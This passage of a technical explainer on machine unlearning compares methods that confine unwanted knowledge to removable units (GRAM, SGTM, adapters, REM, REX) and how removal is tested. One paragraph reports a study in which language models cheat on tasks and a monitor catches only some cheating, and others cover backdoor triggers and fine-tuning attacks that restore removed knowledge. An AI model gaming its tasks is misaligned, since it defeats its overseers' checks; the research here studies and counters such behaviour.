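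- The *core robustness* is the probability that a batch of general text also activates and updates one randomly chosen module. It was 0.2.

The spread controls the trade-off between clean separation and a capable model. At zero, the core learns nothing directly from domain text, so it also misses anything that text could have taught it about language in general. At one, the core learns from all of the domain text, so deletion removes little. Core robustness is included because a core that has never been trained with a module on does worse when one is switched on. But if a module is on in every general batch, the core comes to depend on having one and does worse when they are all off.

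Roland and colleagues measure the results as a compute ratio, which converts a loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ to its loss on domain $i$ after $s$ steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. For a model $\mathcal{M}$ with loss $\ell(\mathcal{M}, D_i)$, the ratio is

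$$\text{CR}(\mathcal{M}, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(\mathcal{M}, D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(\mathcal{M}_{\text{ordinary}}, D_i)\big)}.$$

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Such a model still predicts virology text well, partly because the ability to predict English is enough to predict much of a virology paper.

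The next table shows this for a small model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics as the removable domains. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training to make a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
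| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM performs almost the same as filtering here, but needs one training run instead of five. Even a model trained without any stories about aliens scores 0.78 on the removed topics, because children's stories are so similar. DEMix does badly at everything because it has no shared core. Each expert has to learn basic English separately, and the four topic experts had little text to learn it from.

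The result held for real sensitive subjects. Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four domains. GRAM again came close to matching filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. It also resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens from a removed domain about as well as filtering did, while the same fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's removal. Roland and colleagues expect that an attack larger than this modest one would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

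They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to data filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed domains, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The attack also stayed the same size while the training data grew, which would make bigger models look more resistant. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to extra repetition of virology text, which they had left in even though a change in how they combined updates from different batches had made it unnecessary.

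All these results measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether it could answer a dangerous question. Roland and colleagues also don't yet know whether the separation would remain after instruction tuning.

### LoRA adapters and AdapterSwap

LoRA, a common low-compute way to fine-tune a model, came closest to GRAM in these tests. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries, so the layer uses $W + BA$. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text alone, then trained one set of these corrections, called an adapter, for each domain. Deleting the virology adapter leaves a model that has never trained on virology, provided the labels were complete. With the same total compute, this method closely matched GRAM at every model size from 50 million parameters up.

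GRAM differed from adapters in two ways. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, but switching on several adapters together lowered performance in each domain. A GRAM model with four modules can therefore serve sixteen combinations of subjects. The other difference appears when labels are missing.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler version of the same idea for a company's own documents. It takes already trained language models with about 7 billion parameters, divides new documents into groups and trains one adapter on each group. When a user asks a question, a separate program picks the best-fitting adapter from those the user may access. If the company has to delete a document, it retrains only the adapter that learned from it.

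Fleshman and colleagues tested this on pages from 21 websites. Retraining one adapter was up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. Before a deletion, the models completed the documents with a perplexity between 1.4 and 2.9, where 1 means perfect prediction. Afterwards, it was between 11.9 and 25.8. The program picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, and combining two adapters raised one model's perplexity from 3 to 588.

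Fleshman and colleagues can give a strong guarantee because the documents update only the adapters, not the base model. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the base model learned in its own pretraining. Removing an adapter is also untraining in the narrow sense, so if other groups contain similar documents, their adapters keep what they learned.

### Absorption when labels are missing

Filtering and separate adapters both depend on good labels, because any unlabelled virology paper goes into the general training data. Roland and colleagues tested this with 400-million-parameter models by removing the labels from half of the training text. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with the core and every module active, so all of them learned from it. After the deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.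 On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

This result is surprising because GRAM trained on *more* virology than the filtered model but ended up with less knowledge of it. Cloud and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for such results, which they called absorption. Labelled text first trains a module to predict virology text. When the network then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is active and already helps predict it. This makes the error smaller, so the rest of the network learns less about virology.

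Suppose the core alone would give the correct next word in a virology paper a 5% probability. The error signal on that word's score is one minus the probability, or 0.95. If the virology module raises the probability to 80%, the signal drops to 0.20 for the whole network. The module also gets this weaker signal, but it has already learned the material.

On this account, absorption happens only if the module is active on unlabelled text. The DEMix result is consistent with this, because its tree expert never took part in predicting the unlabelled tree stories, and DEMix showed no absorption. Absorption also seems to extend beyond close copies of the labelled text. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal representation. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and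 "Sacramento".

The most direct evidence comes from SGTM. Shilov and colleagues gave the bilingual model new stories without any masks and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories would mostly change the dedicated units, and English stories would mostly change the base model. So once the units have specialised, Spanish text would mostly change them even when it is unlabelled.

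But the base model's weights would change almost as much from a Spanish story as from an English one. Shilov and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish the base model learns, and suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels, which gave its units every chance to specialise, so the measurement doesn't show how the separation develops when half of the labels are missing from the start. Roland and colleagues attribute their own result to absorption, but they list as an open question whether a direct investigation would support that explanation.

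Unlabelled virology papers correspond to the undiscovered photographs in the poisoned classifier example, and removing half of the labels corresponds to a discovery rate of 50%. Filtering fails for the same reason as retraining on the retain set, because both leave the unidentified examples in the training data. Here too, absorption should depend on whether the unwanted examples share patterns. Virology papers share vocabulary and facts, so a module trained on some of them can help to predict the rest. A module that had learned 100 random label errors would not help to predict the next one.

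A missed photograph has less opportunity to be absorbed in REM than an unlabelled virology paper has in GRAM. In the example layer, the photograph's random mask activates about a fifth of the channel that has learned the trigger, while the paper activates the whole virology module. GRAM's module can also specialise while the core is still learning the subject, but REM starts from a base model that already knows the trigger.

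Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, much as Goel and colleagues assumed that an audit finds a random sample of the corrupted data. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, a classifier that recognises virology by its technical terms would consistently miss informal discussions, and a module that had never trained on such text might absorb less of it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

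### Reserving units early or adding them late

A developer who uses GRAM has to choose the sensitive domains in advance and label at least part of the text. Example-Tied Dropout and Memorization Sinks require neither, but they miss shared concepts. With REM and REX, the developer can wait until the problem is known.

Pretraining a new model with GRAM takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary run, but somewhat reduces general performance. Applying GRAM to a finished model would require repeating pretraining, whereas REM and REX need only a small fraction of the original training.

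Reserving the removable units before training appears to separate unwanted knowledge much more cleanly. GRAM and SGTM came close to models trained on filtered data, even after fine-tuning, while deleting REX's experts removed only part of the biology knowledge. The comparison is uneven because the early methods were tested on much smaller models and scored on text prediction. Nobody seems to have tested an early and a late method of this kind on the same model. Still, the difference makes sense, since only a late method has to remove knowledge that the base model already holds.

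Overlapping knowledge remains a problem whether the units are reserved before or after training. SGTM removed a good deal of medicine and chemistry knowledge along with biology, and REX removed harmless biology and health knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes GRAM for a general audience, calls this a deeper open problem and says some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, also describes the results as preliminary. The method has not been used in any of its production models, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

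Researchers have since applied the same approach to models that have finished pretraining. In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues added removable adapters to existing models of up to 32 billion parameters before training them further (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). When a monitor caught a model cheating on a task, only the removable adapter learned from that attempt. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat, yet deleting the adapter left almost no cheating of any kind. The units still have to be in place before the model learns what they are meant to hold, so this would not remove virology learned in pretraining.

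## How can one tell whether the influence has moved into the removed units?

Suppose a language model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, but only 30% after its developer deletes the units meant to hold virology. The deleted units may have held the knowledge. Or the knowledge may still be in the rest of the model, which can no longer use it, perhaps because the deleted units carried the signal that a question was about virology. The deletion may also have damaged a more general ability, such as reading technical English, and so lowered the virology score along with everything else that depends on that ability.

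The difference matters after release because knowledge that remains in the base model can return when someone fine-tunes it, while general damage makes the model worse even for people who never ask about virology. Four tests help distinguish the explanations.

| Test | The influence left with the units | The influence is still in the base model | The removal did general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
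| Switch the units back on | Answers return | Answers return | Answers return |
| Remove the same number of random units instead | Little change | Little change | Similar fall |
| Train the base model further | It learns the subject about as slowly as a model that never saw the data | Answers return much sooner | Answers return along with other abilities, even if the training text is about something else |
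| Compare related abilities with those of a model that never saw the data | About equal | About equal | Clearly worse |

### What the tests can show

Switching the units on and off gives the same result under all three explanations, so it shows that the answers depend on the units but not that the units store them. In REM and REX, the units hold a new copy of the influence, and a separate step weakens the original. Finding a working copy in the units therefore doesn't show how much of the original is left.

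Removing an equal number of random units tests whether the network can work without that many units. But it doesn't detect whether the dedicated units hold some general ability as well as virology, because random units would probably hold neither.

A relearning test needs training text that doesn't contain the answers, since any model can learn facts it reads. It also needs a comparison model that never saw the data, to show how quickly a model learns from scratch. If the unlearned model recovers the answers much sooner than the comparison model learns them, some of the influence was still in its weights. If the answers don't come back, longer or better-chosen training might still recover them.

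Comparing the model with one that was never trained on the data comes closest to the definition of unlearning, but for a large language model this requires repeating pretraining on filtered text.

### LACUNA and personal data in known weights

These tests all examine a model's behavior. A more direct test would check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that hold the unwanted data's influence, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are. Researchers can estimate which ones they are, but comparing an unlearning method with such an estimate only shows whether the two agree, and both could be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues avoided this problem in *LACUNA* (July 2026) by choosing, before the model saw the unwanted data, which weights would hold its influence.

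They started from two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of general text, 1.4 billion tokens about invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. The tests used four kinds of personal detail: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own mask. Here, a mask is a list of the individual weights that training may change, not a list of active units. Each mask covers a random 5% of the eligible weights, and no two masks overlap. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks of the network. When the model trains on text about a person in group $g$, weight $\theta_i$ changes by

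$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i^{(g)}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 inside the group's mask and 0 outside it. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. General text can change every weight.

Three groups make up the forget set and three the retain set, so the weights to target are 15% of those eligible. Smaller masks would have given a more exact location, but neither model memorized enough with masks of 1% or 2%. Both models scored about as well on general tests after this training as before. The unlearning tests used only people whose details the model could reproduce.

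To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues gave each weight a score $s$ for how much an unlearning method had changed it. They then calculated

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}],$$

the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's masks has a higher score than a random weight outside them. A value of 1 means that the method changed the right weights more than all the others, and 0.5 is what a method would get by ignoring location. They tried several scores, including the size of the change and how far it reversed the change made when the model learned the personal data. For each method, they reported whichever score gave the highest precision.

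They tested three current methods. SimNPO is a simplified version of Negative Preference Optimization. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in a few chosen layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the network to change. For comparison, they also tested a simple method, gradient difference, and let it change only the weights at the true location. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model still got right.

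| Method | Still reproduced, 1B | Still reproduced, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Gradient difference with the true location | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.915 | 0.911 |

The other three kinds of detail gave almost the same precision, at most 0.516 for the current methods and at least 0.910 for the method given the true location. The high value is expected because that method could change only the right weights. More importantly, this simple method forgot at least as much as the others here and did little general damage. On the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, so part of its apparent forgetting may be general damage. MemFlex suppressed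 the email addresses on that model as effectively as the method given the true location, but its changes were unrelated to where the addresses were stored.

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten ones resurfaced. Many email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the method given the true location. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented this as well as that method did. Changing the right weights seems to make forgetting last longer, but it isn't always necessary.

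Knowledge scattered over random individual weights is also an artificial target, particularly for methods that edit whole layers. But measuring precision only within the layers that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit didn't improve their results. None of the methods tested adds units, so LACUNA doesn't show whether REM or REX clears the original location. It does support their underlying idea that removal works better when the developer knows where the influence is.

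### Neurons that serve both sets

In LACUNA, the forget set and the retain set have separate weights, unlike in ordinary training. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, estimated how much the neurons used for the two sets overlap in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They raised each neuron's output from zero to its normal value in a few steps and added up the estimated effect on the loss. Of 32,768 neurons, 1,768 mattered only to the forget set and 14,968 mattered to both.

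These counts are only a rough guide. The same figure lists 2,802 neurons as belonging to both of the masks it compares, which is impossible if one mask has only 1,768. The two sets also contained very similar examples, which should increase the overlap. And nobody can check the method's estimates of location in an ordinary model.

The overlap probably also varies between models. On the same benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues marked 23,089 of the small model's neurons as important to the forget set, but only 1,870 of 131,072 in Llama-2-7B, even though they used a looser threshold for Llama. Where most of these neurons also matter to the retain set, deleting them would harm performance on that set too. This is a good reason to add new units instead of deleting existing ones, but it also means much of the original influence may be in neurons the developer has to keep.

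### Damage that an average conceals

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* how damage to closely related knowledge can go unnoticed. They trained a classifier to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, including fish, and then tried to make it forget aquarium fish. They measured accuracy separately on the four other kinds of fish and on the 95 remaining classes.

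The unlearning method DELETE lowered training accuracy on aquarium fish to zero and kept it at 98.4% on the 95 unrelated classes. But accuracy on the other fish classes fell from 100% to 3.6%, so the classifier had largely stopped predicting any kind of fish. Averaged over all 99 retained classes, accuracy would be about 94.5%, which looks like a successful removal with little damage to other classes.

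Zero accuracy on aquarium fish should be a warning. A model trained without them would probably still classify many of them as fish, because it had learned from the other four kinds. Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set rather than trying to match such a model. Their method first raises the loss on the forget set, then restores the related classes with updates chosen to preserve the forgetting. It reached zero accuracy on aquarium fish while keeping 98.2% on the other fish.

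The same problem can arise when correcting bad labels. In another test, they trained a text classifier on data that labelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. SalUn, a method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, reduced the share of these sentences classified as normal from 85% to 14%. But accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 98% to 61%. Tests of removable units should therefore separately measure the knowledge closest to what was removed, such as recognition of genuine aeroplanes for the poisoned classifier, or ordinary medicine for a model without its virology units.

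### Information that remains after accuracy reaches zero

SalUn is based on the assumption that it matters which weights an unlearning method changes. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026). They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give one class random wrong labels so that it would forget the whole class. One version updated the weights that SalUn selects, another updated the same number of random weights, and a third updated all of them.

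All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then averaged the network's internal features for five images from that class and checked how many of its other images were closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes.

| Network | Images of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn's weights updated | 93.2% |
| Random weights updated | 93.9% |
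| All weights updated | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

The forgotten class was almost as easy to recover whichever weights the method had changed, and much easier to recover than in a network that had never seen it. Habbati and colleagues link this to the fact that about 92% of the gradients' squared size was already in the later layers before they applied any mask. Yet when they froze the last block and the output layer and updated only earlier weights, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Changes almost anywhere in the network can evidently make a model stop giving an answer.

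The retrained network is an essential comparison for these tests. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the internal features) recognised 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn, but it also recognised 91.8% in the retrained network, so most of that success came from features learned on other classes rather than from a failure to forget. On CIFAR-100, the five-image test was inconclusive because the retrained network scored about the same as the unlearned ones.

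This study removed whole classes from one type of network and added no units. Still, it suggests that researchers could usefully check REM's final base model for internal signs of the trigger, even when the model no longer outputs "aeroplane".

### Which tests REM has passed

Removal is easier to test with corrupted data than with hazardous knowledge, because successful removal should improve the model's answers. If a classifier starts to label poisoned photographs correctly while its accuracy on clean photographs stays the same, general damage can't explain the change. REM achieves this on the trigger task, which leaves open whether any of the trigger remains in the base model.

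The on-and-off trace shows that the added neurons had learned the trigger and that the base model no longer responded to it. But the base model might still contain a link between white pixels and "aeroplane" that is too weak to change an answer. Schoepf and colleagues report no relearning test that could reveal this. Such a test could train the repaired network on a few marked photographs and check whether the backdoor appears sooner than in a network that never had one. The result would matter to a team that plans to keep training its classifier on data that may still contain some poison.

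The REM paper also doesn't report removing random neurons as a control, though REM needs this control less than other methods do. Its base model was a complete classifier before the new neurons were added, so discarding them only returns the network to its original size. The control would be more useful among the added neurons. If removing the shared channel stopped the corrupted answers but removing the same number of other added neurons didn't, the shared mask would be working as intended.

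Their comparison with retraining includes a model that never saw the corruption only when the audit has found all of it.

### Which tests the language models have passed

Jin and colleagues ran more of these tests on REX. The results of reattaching the experts and of deleting random ones suggest that removing the experts removed some of the knowledge, but the rebound during fine-tuning suggests that a good deal stayed in the base model. The first two explanations therefore both seem partly true.

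REX's large loss on biology and health questions also suggests wider damage, similar to the loss on the other fish, although removing the experts changed the score by a median of only 0.6 points across 48 comparisons on general tests. Some of REX's loss may be unavoidable, since a model that had never read any biology papers would also know less medicine. Nobody can say how much without such a model for comparison.

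GRAM resisted brief fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered text. This comparison is the most demanding one, and the result is stronger evidence than any available for REM or REX that removing the units also removed the influence of the unwanted data.

### Deletion for privacy is a different goal

Suppose someone asks the team to delete a correctly labelled picture of their cat from the classifier's 50,000 training photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues class this as untraining. High healing doesn't show that it has succeeded, because a network could label every corrupted photograph correctly and still reveal which photographs it was trained on.

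The usual test for privacy is membership inference. An attacker tries to guess whether the model trained on a particular example from its behaviour, such as unusually high confidence. The attacker should do no better against the unlearned model than against one retrained without the removed data. Schoepf and colleagues report no such test for REM, which they designed for corrupted data.

REM's design may reduce privacy. A retrained classifier would probably still recognise the cat, but REM pushes the base model away from the labels in the forget set, which are correct here. If the repair did not fully undo this, the model's unusually low confidence on the photograph could reveal that somebody had asked to delete it. REM also trains on the forget set again during the repair, so the final base weights still depend on that data.

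Membership inference is equally unsuitable as the only test for a backdoor. A model might show no sign of having trained on the 100 poisoned photographs the audit found, yet still have the backdoor because of the 900 the audit missed. Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar point about differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. Removing one example from such a model may require no change, but the model can still have learned a dangerous behaviour that many examples share. The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest version, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records.

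Dedicated units can support a privacy guarantee if the private data never changes anything else. AdapterSwap meets this condition, but GRAM's main experiment doesn't, because the core also learned from some of the sensitive text.
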